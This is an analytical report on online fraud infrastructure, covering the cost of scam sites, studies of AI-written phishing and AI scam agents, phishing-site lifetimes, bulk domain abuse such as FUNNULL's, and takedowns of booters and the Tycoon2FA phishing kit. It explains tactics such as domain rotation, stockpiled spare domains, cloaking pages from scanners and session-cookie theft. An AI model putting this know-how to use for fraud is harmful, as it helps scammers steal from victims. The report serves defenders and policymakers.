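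An advertising account needs a means of payment and has to pass the platform's checks. AI can help with the adverts. OpenAI's investigators saw people running an investment scam, very likely Nigerian, ask ChatGPT how to reach people through social media ads. But fake-shop operators pay for advertising with stolen cards, according to Recorded Future, so advertising was already close to free for groups that do this.

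Merchant accounts seem to have stayed expensive. Recorded Future calls them "costly to acquire", without giving a price, and describes operators who rotate accounts between shops and hide the connection so that the accounts last longer. That effort suggests the accounts are expensive to replace. AI might help indirectly by writing a convincing website for the company that applies for the account, but an acquiring bank still has to approve the application, and someone still has to own the bank account that receives the money.

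### Controlled tests of AI-written and AI-run scams

Experiments can compare AI-written phishing emails with human-written ones, which case reports do not. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. In the group that received a generic phishing email, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to each recipient, 54% for tailored emails that an AI system had researched and written without help, and 56% when a person checked and corrected the AI's work. With about 25 people in each group, one extra click moves the rate by about four percentage points, so the results show no real difference between the three kinds of tailored email.

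AI had done worse a year earlier. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), by Heiding and colleagues, tested emails on 112 people. GPT-4's emails drew clicks from 30–44% of recipients, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using rules about what makes a message convincing. The two experiments differ in design, but they suggest that AI caught up with skilled human writers in about a year. The models in the later test are now two years old, and current ones may well do better.

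A fraud group that already employed skilled writers can save their wages, while one that used to send generic emails can earn more from each front. If earnings rose in proportion to clicks, a front that made $50 an hour would make $225, and the time needed to break even on the same $500 front would fall from 10 hours to just over two. This probably overstates the gain, since many people who click a link never enter a password or send money.

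*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, the study of romance-baiting scams, describes the workforce and also reports a conversation experiment. Over a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with human operators and an AI agent without knowing which was which. They trusted the AI agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. In such a small sample, a handful of people account for the gap, and complying with a request in a study is much easier than handing over savings. But a fraud group could save on wages even if the AI only matched human operators.

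One warning sign of fraud is quickly disappearing as AI-generated images become harder to recognise. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, US adults recognised AI-generated images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed a much larger set of about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 people, who were right 62% of the time. They did best with portraits, which a fake management page needs. However, they knew that some of the images were fake, and somebody reading about Corvane's directors has no such warning.

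Cloned voices are similarly hard to detect. Barrington, Cooper and Farid found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025) that listeners thought a clone and the original voice were the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a clone as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Neither the image tests nor the voice test measured whether people lost more money as a result.

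### How much was already cheap

Fronts came back quickly long before generative AI, as the rock-phish gang's did in 2007, so a quick return alone doesn't show that AI rebuilds them. Phishing kits, which are ready-made copies of a bank's or delivery company's pages, let a buyer put up a site without designing anything. If a front made from a template costs $20, AI can save at most $20 on it.

Much of what helps a group survive the loss of an account is also ordinary software and services rather than AI. The software that Di Girolamo examined came with affiliated services for renting phone numbers and issuing virtual payment cards. One product advertised that it could move data permanently out of banned accounts, which would keep the victim list intact when a front disappears.

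OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also points to gradual improvement. It reports that offenders were fitting AI into their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. A Cambodian scam network, for instance, used AI to try to become more efficient and make fewer errors.

National loss figures can't settle the question. Di Girolamo notes that reported fraud losses in the United States rose from $5.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2024. ChatGPT came out near the end of 2022, so the timing partly fits, but scam compounds were growing over the same period. Changes in reporting could also explain the rise. The Associated Press cites a Federal Trade Commission estimate that Americans actually lost nearly $200 billion in 2024, which would mean that only about 6% of losses were reported. If that share had been 3% in 2021, reported losses would have doubled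 with no increase in fraud.

A better test would compare AI-built and template-built fronts used for the same kind of fraud in the same months, looking at what they cost, how long they lasted and how quickly the group replaced them. Few datasets allow this. A page on an AI website builder is easy to identify, but a template filled with AI-written text looks like any other template. The two methods are also merging. Recorded Future reports that Darcula, a phishing kit, added AI features in April 2025 that generate forms and translate them into any language, so a page made using them is both template-built and AI-built.

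Generative AI is more likely to have made it cheaper for fraud groups to extend their reach than to rebuild after a takedown. A group that can write fluently in any language can take a template that has stopped working in one country and use it in another, and it can change its story more easily. The network in OpenAI's 2026 investigation ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time, and Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes other banned accounts that posed as law firms and US officials. If AI makes these moves cheaper, it increases displacement even when each new website costs the same as before. This is an inference from what the groups do, since nobody has measured how often they moved between countries or scams before they had AI.

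### AI for detection and removal

Defenders can use the same cheap models, and they have most to gain from finding fronts they now miss. Automated checking is affordable even at a very large scale. Interisle's figures for 2025 imply about 84 million new generic domains, roughly four-fifths of them honest. Asking a model one question about each domain would cost about $34,000, at $0.0004 a question. Reading whole pages and rechecking them later would cost more, but the price is unlikely to be the main obstacle. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the 67 million honest domains, somebody would have to review about 670,000 mistakes or risk suspending real businesses.

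AI detects some kinds of fraud much better than others. In the 2024 phishing experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified more than 90% of phishing emails with few false alarms. But the commercial safety filters tested in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* caught none of the romance-baiting conversations. A phishing email contains the whole trick, whereas a romance scam takes weeks, and most of its messages would be harmless in any other conversation.

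Fraudsters can also hide the fraudulent page from detection models. Recorded Future describes fake shops that show an innocent page to visitors who look like security researchers, and a model can't detect fraud on a page it isn't given. Faster detection also doesn't guarantee faster removal. AI can gather evidence and draft a notice in minutes, but the host or registrar still has to decide what to do with it.

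AI companies can stop some misuse of their tools by refusing requests and banning accounts. OpenAI began its 2026 investigation after a lead from WhatsApp, and it shared what it found with other companies and the authorities. OpenAI had used AI translation to speed up its earlier investigation of the six-language job scam. Refusing individual requests is harder, since a scammer's request to translate "How was your day?" looks the same as anyone else's.

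Banning an AI account is a kind of takedown, and the user can often switch to another company's model. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding offenders who used several companies' models. The worker-monitoring tool in Di Girolamo's study drew on American, French and Chinese models, so one company's ban would probably not have stopped it. Outside fraud, Digital Watch describes how users of accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement carried on with other tools after ChatGPT refused to help.

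Website builders may be better placed to act, because they often host the sites they generate. A builder can see that a page copies a bank's logo and asks for a password, then remove it along with everything else from the same account. The tens of thousands of malicious addresses on Lovable show that many such pages still got online. A group the builder turns away can go back to an ordinary template on another company's server.

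## How long fraud sites last and how quickly new domains replace them

In the spring of 2007, ordinary phishing sites stayed online for an average of 62 hours after being reported. Moore and Clayton got this figure by checking 1,695 sites twice an hour until they disappeared. Half were gone within 20 hours, but the longest-lasting stayed up for more than 17 weeks. Domains belonging to the rock-phish gang, which rotated both its domain names and its relay machines, lasted 95 hours on average, with a median of 55.

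Most phishing sites now disappear much sooner than they did in 2007. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses over five months and checked each one every 30 minutes. The median lifetime after detection was 5.5 hours, almost three-quarters shorter than in 2007, but the mean was 54 hours, only about an eighth shorter.

Part of the fall in the median may come from how the researchers counted. Moore and Clayton merged duplicate reports of the same site and kept retrying an unresponsive site for at least 48 hours. Lee and colleagues counted every address separately and stopped after three consecutive failed visits, although about 3% of addresses later came back. Suspending one domain can end many addresses at once, so a big campaign that defenders remove quickly pulls the median down. Fake US Postal Service pages made up 11% of the addresses and had a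 median lifetime of 1.8 hours, compared with 8.7 hours for fake Facebook pages.

Both studies cover only phishing, so they say little about fake brokers such as Corvane.

### Why the mean and the median differ

Before a fraud site comes down, somebody has to notice it, a report has to reach the right company, and that company has to recognise the fraud and act. For most sites this happens quickly, but delays at one or two of these steps can keep a site online for weeks. A few such sites raise the mean lifetime a great deal but barely change the median.

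Moore and Clayton found that lifetimes in 2007 fitted a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the lifetimes follow a bell curve. If that curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

median = e^μ and mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

The lognormal curve fitted to the lifetimes of ordinary phishing sites has μ = 3.01 and σ = 1.47, which gives a median of 20 hours and a mean of 60. On this curve, the 23% of sites that outlast the mean account for about 77% of the total time phishing sites spend online. If fronts earned at a steady rate, most of the fraudsters' income would come from the minority that defenders were slow to remove.

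The mean was about three times the median in 2007 and about ten times the median in the newer data. Typical removals seem to have become faster, while the slowest have hardly improved. However, the newer mean of 54 hours is less reliable than the median. Lee and colleagues also report averages of 56 hours for sites that Google's blocklist caught and 36 hours for sites it missed, which can't combine to make 54.

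Lee and colleagues found that sites that changed their appearance more than 100 times had a median lifetime of 17 days, compared with under two hours for sites that changed once. They suggest that some sites survive by changing, but the comparison can't show this. Their crawler took one screenshot every half hour, so it needed at least 50 hours to record 100 changes, and any site that went offline sooner couldn't be counted in the first group.

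### How a page can vanish while its domain survives

Domains last longer than pages. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) studied 690,502 phishing domains over 39 months. On average, a domain stayed in its registry's zone file (the published list of working domains under an ending such as .com) for 11.5 days after detection, or 23 days if its name closely imitated a brand's own.

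A browser reaches a page in three steps. It finds the domain's name servers through the zone file, gets the IP address (the numerical address) of a machine from one of those servers, and loads the page from that machine. A host that deletes the page breaks only the last step. If Corvane's host did this, the group could upload the same files elsewhere and change one record at the name server, and every link in its old adverts would work again. A registrar that suspends the domain removes it from the zone file, so the old links stop working wherever the files are.

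| Study | What the researchers timed | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Clayton, ordinary phishing | Report until the site disappeared | 62 hours | 20 hours |
| Moore and Clayton, rock-phish domains | Report until the domain stopped working | 95 hours | 55 hours |
| Lee and colleagues | Detection until the address stopped working | 54 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Lim and colleagues | Detection until the domain left the zone file | 11.5 days | Not given |

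The last two rows seem hard to reconcile. Lee and colleagues found that 67% of the domains they examined ended with the name no longer resolving, 27% with a missing page, and about 5% with a server that didn't answer. If most sites go down because their names stop resolving, and half go down within six hours, we might expect the names to leave the zone file just as fast.

One reason they don't is that a name can stop working when whoever runs its name servers deletes its record, even though the name stays in the zone file. 44% of the failed names were on web-hosting services, which often give customers an address under the service's own domain. The service can delete that address immediately without removing a domain from any zone file. Finally, 11.5 days is a mean, and a few names that last for months could account for much of it.

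Fraudsters also delete or abandon pages themselves, and the studies can't separate those cases from takedowns. Some pages therefore had short lifetimes because their campaigns had finished.

### Whether removal comes before the victims

Companies that sell takedowns report much faster removal. Netcraft's *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* puts the company's median removal time at 33 minutes and the industry norm at about 24 hours. Both figures come from Netcraft itself, which publishes no sample or method alongside them.

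How much that speed helps depends on when victims arrive. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research on PayPal-related phishing in which about 21 hours passed between the first and last victim's visit. If visits were spread evenly over those 21 hours and defenders found the site as soon as it opened, removal after 24 hours would protect nobody, removal after 5.5 hours would spare about 74% of victims, and removal after 33 minutes would spare 97%.

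Defenders rarely find a site that early. Lim and colleagues cite research indicating that 75% of victims may reach a phishing site before blocklists list it. If so, removing a site as soon as it is listed would spare only the remaining quarter, and detecting sites earlier would help much more than removing listed sites a few minutes faster.

Blocklists have the same problem. Google Safe Browsing, the list built into Chrome, Safari and Firefox, listed 18% of the addresses that Lee and colleagues followed, and 84% of those listings came after the site had gone. This implies it listed about 3% of the addresses while they were live. Google Safe Browsing did better than the seven other lists in the comparison.

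In the break-even model, a $20 front pays for itself in 24 minutes, which is shorter than even Netcraft's 33 minutes. Netcraft nevertheless reports that attacks on its customers fell 44% over five years, while attacks rose elsewhere. It attributes the fall to attackers moving to easier targets. This is displacement, so other companies may be receiving attacks that would otherwise have hit Netcraft's customers.

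### How many domains are waiting

A fraud group's stock of spare domains can be far larger than Corvane's forty. *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites. One retail scam used more than 1,200 lookalike .shop domains, all on a single IP address. The shops shared code and the design of their payment pages, which collected card numbers and security codes.

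Akamai also found that operators buy such names in bulk and leave them unused for weeks or months to build up a clean record. Reused kits, hosting and payment systems then generally let a replacement appear within hours, though Akamai did not report timings for the 1,200 shops specifically. Suspending one name would have achieved little, because over 1,100 others led to the same server. The hosting company could have cut them all off at once, but the operators could then have used a script to point the names at a new server.

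Fake road-toll messages in the United States relied on a similar stock of domain names. *Infrastructure Patterns in Toll Scam Domains* (Munny, Alam and colleagues, 2025) analysed 67,907 names that the State of Oklahoma had confirmed as toll scams. One provider had sold 73% of them, and 87% used one of five endings. More than half were registered in the first three months of 2025, in bursts that suggest automated buying.

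Interisle (2026) estimates that criminals bought about 20% of new generic domains in 2025. It compared the year's 85 million new names with eight blocklists and several lists from police and court cases. By 18 May 2026, only 10% of the names had appeared on a list. That is 8.5 million names, or about 23,000 for each day of 2025.

The rest of the 20% is a projection, partly to allow for names that criminals leave unused for months. Between June and December 2025, blocklists added 2.32 million names registered in 2024, so Interisle assumed that about another 2% of the 2025 names would be listed by the end of 2026. That brings the total to 10.1 million. Interisle then allowed for names that the lists miss. ICANN researchers had examined batches of names from early 2025 and found two unlisted names for every three listed ones. Increasing 10.1 million by two-thirds gives 16.8 million, or 20%.

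These two additions probably overlap, because some of the unlisted domains in ICANN's batches would have been blocklisted later. Without the allowance for late listings, the total is 14.2 million, or 17%.

The two-thirds figure is also uncertain. It comes from a single quarter, and a name can share a batch with a malicious one without being malicious itself. When Interisle looked for linked names under three domain endings, it found 38%, 41% and 63% more, all below two-thirds. Using 38% and leaving out late listings gives an estimate of 11.7 million, or 14%. But two-thirds could also be too low, because ICANN's researchers excluded batches of more than 1,000 names, and fraud groups often buy much larger batches.

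Even the 10% figure includes more than fraud sites, because the blocklists also cover malware and other risks. Counts also depend heavily on which lists are used. For November 2025, Interisle counted 299,369 phishing domains, while the NetBeacon Institute, which uses fewer sources, counted 28,076. Interisle's sponsors include two blocklist providers, though it says they did not influence the findings. The 20% projection is plausible, but a range of about 14% to 20% would describe the evidence better.

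### FUNNULL after the sanctions

FUNNULL supplied criminal groups in Southeast Asia with the kind of front that Corvane's operators had to build themselves. It was a content delivery network, a service that delivers websites to visitors from servers in many places. It also registered the groups' domains, perhaps more than a million, using software that generated the names. According to Interisle, FUNNULL was linked to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI. American victims of these sites reported losing more than $200 million, an average of over $150,000 each.

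On 29 May 2025, the US government imposed sanctions on FUNNULL and its administrator. American companies had to freeze its assets and stop dealing with it. The FBI also published more than 332,000 domain names it had found on FUNNULL's systems. Only 57% of them ever appeared on the blocklists that Interisle monitored, so any defence that relied on those lists would have missed the rest.

Interisle found that the domain ending .loan grew from 7,000 names in January 2024 to 132,258 by September 2025. FUNNULL had apparently registered at least 100,000 of those names. Most consisted only of digits, and FUNNULL had bought much of the range from 00001.loan to 99999.loan. It spread nearby numbers across different endings, registrars and dates. For example, it bought 12529.loan and 12538.loans from different registrars 27 days apart.

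After the sanctions, FUNNULL registered thousands more .loan names, including large sets through registrars in the United States, and most of its older names stayed in the zone file. Interisle did not establish whether those registrars knew who the buyer was. A registrar can refuse a sanctioned customer only if it recognises them, which depends on how it checks buyers' identities.

Interisle then checked how many of the names had been suspended or otherwise removed. It started with blocklisted names and searched for others that had the same registrar, hosting and naming pattern and were bought within minutes of one another. FUNNULL was behind most of the names under .loan and .pink, and many of those under .gift.

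| Ending | Blocklisted names | Removed early | Other linked names found |
|---|---|---|---|
| .loan | 76,892 | 5,541 (7%) | 31,774 |
| .pink | 19,419 | 3,156 (16%) | 8,795 |
| .gift | 528 | 49 (9%) | 332 |

None of the linked names in the last column had been removed by September 2025. The method made a figure near zero likely, so this does not necessarily show a complete failure to follow up. Interisle searched for linked names in the zone files of 30 July and 2 September. If a registrar had suspended a linked name in May, the name would have been missing from both files, and the search would not have found it. The zero therefore covers removals over about five weeks, while the figures for blocklisted names cover a much longer period.

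Three months after the sanctions, at least 31,774 unlisted .loan names that matched runs of known bad ones were still in the zone file. Some may never have hosted a fraud, but they were available for use. A smaller case under .pink is clearer because one registrar sold all 442 names. Each began with "teleg" and ended with four random letters, and the set was for stealing logins from users of the messaging app Telegram. Blocklists caught 77 of the names, and after several months only 34 of the 442 were suspended.

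FUNNULL probably let most of its .loan domains expire. The renewal rate across .loan fell from between 40% and 70% to 4.6% once the new domains reached their first anniversary. A group that plans to abandon a domain within a year loses little when a registrar suspends it in the eleventh month.

### What makes domains easy to get

Lower domain prices go with more malicious registrations, but the link is weaker than Interisle suggests. Interisle cites research showing a 49% rise for each dollar off the price. In the Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, Yevheniya Nosyk, one of the researchers, gives 49% as the effect of a one-dollar discount. A registration price one dollar lower goes with a rise of only 6.6%. Compounded over a price cut from $10 to $2, a 6.6% rise per dollar would mean about 67% more malicious domains, while a 49% rise per dollar would mean 24 times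 as many.

Nosyk and her colleagues compared more than 29,000 malicious and legitimate domains on 73 features of their registrars and domain endings. Malicious domains cost $4.71 on average and legitimate ones $8.62, and nearly half of the malicious domains cost $2 or less. Discounts may be more strongly linked to abuse than low prices are because fraudsters look for promotions and buy heavily while they last.

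Automation had the strongest association with malicious domains. Registrars that offered a free API, which lets a customer's software open accounts and buy domain names automatically, had about five times as many malicious domains. Free web hosting was associated with 88% more phishing domains, according to Interisle's summary of the research. Restrictions on who could register, such as a requirement to live in a particular country, were associated with 63% fewer malicious domains and didn't seem to deter honest buyers.

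*INFERMAL* (2025), the ICANN-funded report from the same project, gives a smaller effect for restrictions, which in one of its models cut the odds that a given domain was malicious by about 19%. The two results measure different things. A restriction that shrinks a registrar's whole business could greatly reduce the number of malicious domains without much changing the share that are malicious.

These are all associations, and registrars that offer an API may also be larger or less careful in other ways, so removing the API might not cut abuse by four-fifths. Price alone also doesn't explain much of the difference in abuse between domain endings. Lim and colleagues list both .top and .xyz at about $1, but Interisle found that 35% of new .top names appeared on a blocklist in 2025, compared with 4% of new .xyz names.

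A sudden price change gives somewhat better evidence. Freenom, which gave away domain names under .tk and several other endings, stopped in early 2023. Lim and colleagues counted 10,931 .tk domains registered by phishers in 2022, 1,802 in 2023 and 52 in the first ten months of 2024. Ending the free offer almost certainly helped reduce phishing on .tk.

It is less clear where the phishers went. Lim and colleagues point to .cn, where such registrations rose from 2,045 in 2023 to 7,060 in 2024. But the .cn figure was 9,234 in 2022, before Freenom stopped, so the later rise may be unrelated. The .shop domain is a better candidate, since registrations there rose from 2,790 in 2022 to 11,081 in 2024. Some phishing probably moved there, but we can't tell how much from the counts.

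The same project tested whether faster removal discourages fraudsters from using a registrar. The researchers reported malicious domains to some registrars and compared how long the domains stayed up. Shorter lifetimes had little effect on how many malicious domains a registrar attracted. The researchers suspect that a domain earns enough to be worthwhile even if it is online only briefly. If every registrar takes longer to remove a domain than a cheap front needs to break even, fraudsters have little reason to prefer the slowest registrar.

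### Suspending a whole batch

If registrars checked for linked names, as the proposed ICANN rule would require, they could suspend a customer's whole batch at once, including the spares that single removals leave in place. If Corvane's forty names cost $2 each, losing them all would cost the group only $80 but leave it with no replacement ready. Most of the benefit would come from the delay while the group buys and sets up new names.

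Registrars are well placed to do this because they can see payment details, contact information and the IP addresses customers order from, while outside researchers have to rely on names, dates and hosting. Large operations sometimes buy mostly from one registrar. Dynadot alone had sold 84,449 of the roughly 108,600 .loan names that Interisle associated with abuse, or 78%, so a check by that one company could have covered most of them.

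It is hard to tell which domain names were bought by the same customer. Interisle estimates that 88% of the blocklisted names from 2025 came from bulk registrations, which it defines as ten or more listed names from one registrar, each bought within ten minutes of the last. But Dynadot sold about a million names in 2025 that were later blocklisted, an average of two a minute. At that rate, the ten-minute rule would combine the purchases of many unrelated customers into one enormous batch. The 88% estimate therefore depends on whether the names in a batch also share a pattern and name servers, which Interisle confirmed only for large batches.

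Other definitions give much lower figures. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* found that phishers had acquired 37% of phishing domains through bulk registration services. Lim and colleagues classed only 8% of phishing domains as bulk purchases, because they required the names to be similar and to share a registrar and registration time. A registrar would suspend far more names under the loosest definition than under the strictest.

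Mistakes could affect many people. If there really are two unlisted names for every three on a blocklist, checking all the names from 2025 would have flagged about 5.7 million more, and a 1% error rate would mean 57,000 wrongful suspensions. Honest customers also buy in batches, including companies that protect their brands and web designers who register names for clients. If someone hacked one client's site to host a phishing page, a check based only on the designer's account could take every other client offline.

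In one borderline case, a customer bought at least 350,000 .bond names, such as "work-abroad-18297.bond", evidently for an advertising network. Unrelated criminals then used the network to spread malware. A pattern check would easily link all of these names, but the registrar would still have to decide whether to suspend them all.

Munny and colleagues tested a model that predicted which toll-scam domains would be suspended, using only registration details such as the registrar, domain ending and registration date. It was 80% accurate. But every domain in the data was a confirmed scam, so the test didn't measure how often the model would flag a legitimate one.

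Registrars could freeze the unused domain names in a suspicious batch and ask the buyer to explain them, but require separate evidence before suspending a live site. This would reduce the harm from mistakes, because wrongly freezing a name with no website or email does little damage and is easy to undo. The approach suits strings such as 00044.pink much better than a batch of ordinary business names.

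Registrars already have the power to do most of this. Interisle notes that they all ban illegal activity in their terms of service, and some suspend domains for conduct outside ICANN's definition of abuse. But they often lack a reason to make the effort, because checking costs money and may drive away good customers, while registrars bear almost none of the victims' losses. Five registrars sold half of the blocklisted names from 2025. At one of them, NiceNIC, 88% of new names ended up on a blocklist, compared with under 5% at GoDaddy, the largest registrar.

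ICANN's contracts don't yet change that calculation. Many of FUNNULL's sites were investment scams or illegal casinos, which may not count as DNS abuse. Even if Dynadot had confirmed phishing on one numbered .loan domain, its contract would have required it to act on that domain but not to check the other 84,448.

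## What happened after large coordinated takedowns

When authorities seize many sites on a known date, researchers can compare activity before and after. But other things change at the same time. For instance, police tend to seize attack-for-hire sites just before Christmas, and the holiday itself affects the number of attacks. Researchers can partly correct for this by using earlier data to predict what would have happened without the seizure.

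The most detailed study of this kind covers a related trade rather than fraud itself. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracks what happened after the seizure of "booters", websites that sell DDoS attacks. These attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars, and typical uses include knocking an opponent out of an online game.

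### The booter seizures of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. US prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. On 5 May 2023, US authorities seized another 13 domains, belonging to 11 booters.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters that lost domains | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
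| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from buying a new domain to being online | 8 hours | 2 hours |

The return rate rose from 52% after the December seizures to 100% after those in May. Nine of the 11 booters seized in May had also lost domains in December and come back, so the operators most inclined to quit had already gone. The increase therefore doesn't show that operators had become more determined.

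Those nine were offline for a median of 27 hours, but took a median of only one hour to come back online after buying a domain. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come before the purchase. Some operators waited a few days to see what the police would do next. In the break-even model, the rebuilding delay d would then depend more on the operators' willingness to risk police action than on technical work.

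Most of the returning booters kept their old name and changed only the domain ending, but few visitors followed them. The domains seized in December had drawn 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and two weeks later their replacements drew about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80–90%, although it comes to about 75–80% from these rounded figures. The replacements that opened after the May seizures had almost no visitors.

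The other 23 booters from December never reopened. Two operators gave up openly, offering their source code for sale or looking for freelance programming work, and the rest left quietly.

Even so, the total number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures. Most of the recovery came from new, smaller booters. Customers also knew of other booters, since about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited one seized site visited at least one other.

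### Christmas as a rival explanation

Vu and colleagues used four sources to estimate the effect on attacks: two networks of decoy servers that record attempts to misuse them, alerts from customers of the network company Netscout, and the attack counts that booters publish to impress buyers. They then used a regression model to estimate how far weekly attacks departed from their usual trend and seasonal pattern. The model works on a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient b means a change of e^b − 1. For example, −0.4991 means a fall of 39%.

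| Source | Change after the December 2022 seizures | Change at Christmas 2021, with no seizures |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoy servers | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own counts | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

Vu and colleagues put the fall after the December seizures at 20–40%. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the Hopscotch figure runs from 3% to 62%. Two of the four sources also show a fall of about the same size a year earlier, when there was no takedown. The data cover only two Christmases, which is very little evidence of what normally happens at that time of year.

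The best evidence that the seizures had some effect beyond a holiday lull comes from comparing types of attack. Booters rely heavily on UDP attacks, which bounce traffic off badly configured machines. In the Netscout data, both UDP attacks and TCP attacks, which are less typical of booters, fell at Christmas 2021. After the December 2022 seizures, the model shows a clear fall only in UDP attacks, whereas a holiday lull should have reduced both.

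The seizures therefore probably reduced attacks for a few weeks, but 20–40% is better read as an upper limit on the reduction. The May seizures had no statistically significant effect in any of the four sources.

### What a lost name costs

A booter depends on returning customers, so losing its name is expensive. If a front that earned $50 an hour returns with 80–90% fewer visitors, it might earn $5 to $10 an hour. A $20 replacement would then take two to four hours to pay for itself, instead of 24 minutes.

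A phishing site has no reputation to lose, so a replacement can match the old site's earnings as soon as the next batch of messages goes out. Corvane is somewhere between phishing sites and booters, because it looks for new victims but also has to persuade existing customers to accept a new name. Booters also had to win over existing customers and mostly failed, even though they announced their new addresses on Telegram. Corvane's callers probably do better because they speak to each customer directly, and the customers believe that their savings are in the account.

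The evidence that booters came back quickly therefore applies to fraud fronts more readily than the evidence that booters lost visitors. The latter is more relevant to the businesses that supply fraudsters. Some phishing kits, for example, are now rented as services, with hosting, updates and technical support. Their customers need to know where to find the service and to trust that the police aren't running it. A successful takedown of one such service could also disrupt thousands of frauds at once.

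### Tycoon2FA

Tycoon2FA rented out a kit for breaking into Microsoft 365 and Google accounts for a few hundred dollars a month. When a victim entered a password and security code on a fake login page, the service passed them to the real site and copied the session cookie that came back. The cookie let the renter into the account without another login. According to Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026), by mid-2025 Tycoon2FA accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked.

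On 4 March 2026, Microsoft announced that it had seized 330 of the service's domains under a US court order, including control panels and login pages. Police in six European countries seized other infrastructure. Microsoft also named a developer it believes is in Pakistan, but mentioned no arrests.

Three companies published figures on what happened next, and they seem to disagree:

| Company | What it counted | Before the seizure | After the seizure |
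|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Break-ins to clients' cloud accounts | Normal level for early 2026 | 25% of normal on 4 and 5 March, then back to normal |
| Okta | Phishing attempts on clients' users | 885 in the previous month | 1,470 in the rest of March, 631 in April |
| Microsoft | Emails leading to Tycoon2FA | 15.1 million a month in late 2025 | 1.2 million in June |

CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that the service began recovering on the day the takedown was announced. Some domains and at least one login server had escaped the seizure, and the operators kept registering domains and making decoy pages with generative AI at their usual pace. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) reports new hosting within one to two days. But both companies were describing the first weeks, before the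 largest fall in activity. Microsoft (2026) reports that Tycoon2FA emails fell by 15% in March, 22% in April and 74% in May. So the service could have returned within days and still lost most of its business by the summer.

The seizure's share of that loss is harder to determine. Microsoft says email volume fell 92%, but it compares June with the second half of 2025, and volume had been falling before March. Microsoft's monthly changes imply about 8.7 million emails in February, already 42% below the late-2025 average. From February to June, volume fell about 86%.

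Okta's figures show how misleading the choice of baseline can be. Its count fell 94% from its peak of 11,199 in July 2025 to April 2026, but nearly all of that fall happened before the seizure.

Microsoft suggests that the decline in January may have been due to the end of the holidays, its own action that month against RedVDS, or both. RedVDS rented out cheap virtual computers, which many Tycoon2FA customers used to send their emails.

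The timing also complicates the explanation. Losing servers should have hurt the service immediately, as CrowdStrike saw, while a collapse two months later looks more like customers giving up. Tycoon2FA had lost Cloudflare's protection, which had made its pages harder to scan and remove, and more than 40% of its new domains now used Russia's .ru ending. Customers may have found that the service worked less well. But an unrelated cause in May would produce the same pattern.

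### Where Tycoon2FA's customers went

Some renters moved to competitors. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) found that Mamba 2FA, EvilProxy and other kits were more active in the weeks after the seizure, with some of the activity using tools that had belonged to Tycoon2FA. According to SecurityWeek, Barracuda's total for attacks using four leading kits, including Tycoon2FA, rose from roughly 20 million to over 23 million. Those figures suggest that the takedown changed which kit fraudsters used but did not reduce phishing.

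Microsoft's figures run until June and are more encouraging. The company found that no single service had replaced Tycoon2FA at a similar scale. Tycoon2FA had specialised in phishing that hides behind a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep automated visitors out). Attacks of this kind fell from 11.9 million in March to 2.2 million in June.

But Tycoon2FA accounted for only 41% of this kind of phishing in March and 12% in June. If those shares apply to the number of attacks, attacks that didn't use Tycoon2FA also fell, from about 7 million to 1.9 million. Something else must have caused that drop, unless the seizure also damaged Tycoon2FA's competitors. Malicious calls through Microsoft Teams rose to almost ten times their mid-2025 level, but they had been rising since before the seizure, so they aren't clear evidence of displacement.

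Switching kits is fairly cheap for a renter. If another subscription also costs a few hundred dollars, switching costs no more than one of the $500 fronts in the break-even model. The software isn't scarce either. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 and found that their main working parts were very similar or identical. Barracuda also reports that individual customers had copied and modified Tycoon2FA's code, and seizing the service's own domains doesn't shut down those copies.

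Tycoon2FA itself probably grew through displacement, after earlier action against two competitors, Caffeine and RaccoonO365 (Microsoft, 2026). Some of its own customers now seem to be trying device-code phishing, in which the victim enters a code on a genuine login page and unknowingly gives the attacker access. Okta noticed that recent attacks of this type used many of the same tricks for avoiding detection as Tycoon2FA. In September 2026, Microsoft announced action against EvilTokens, one service that sold these attacks.

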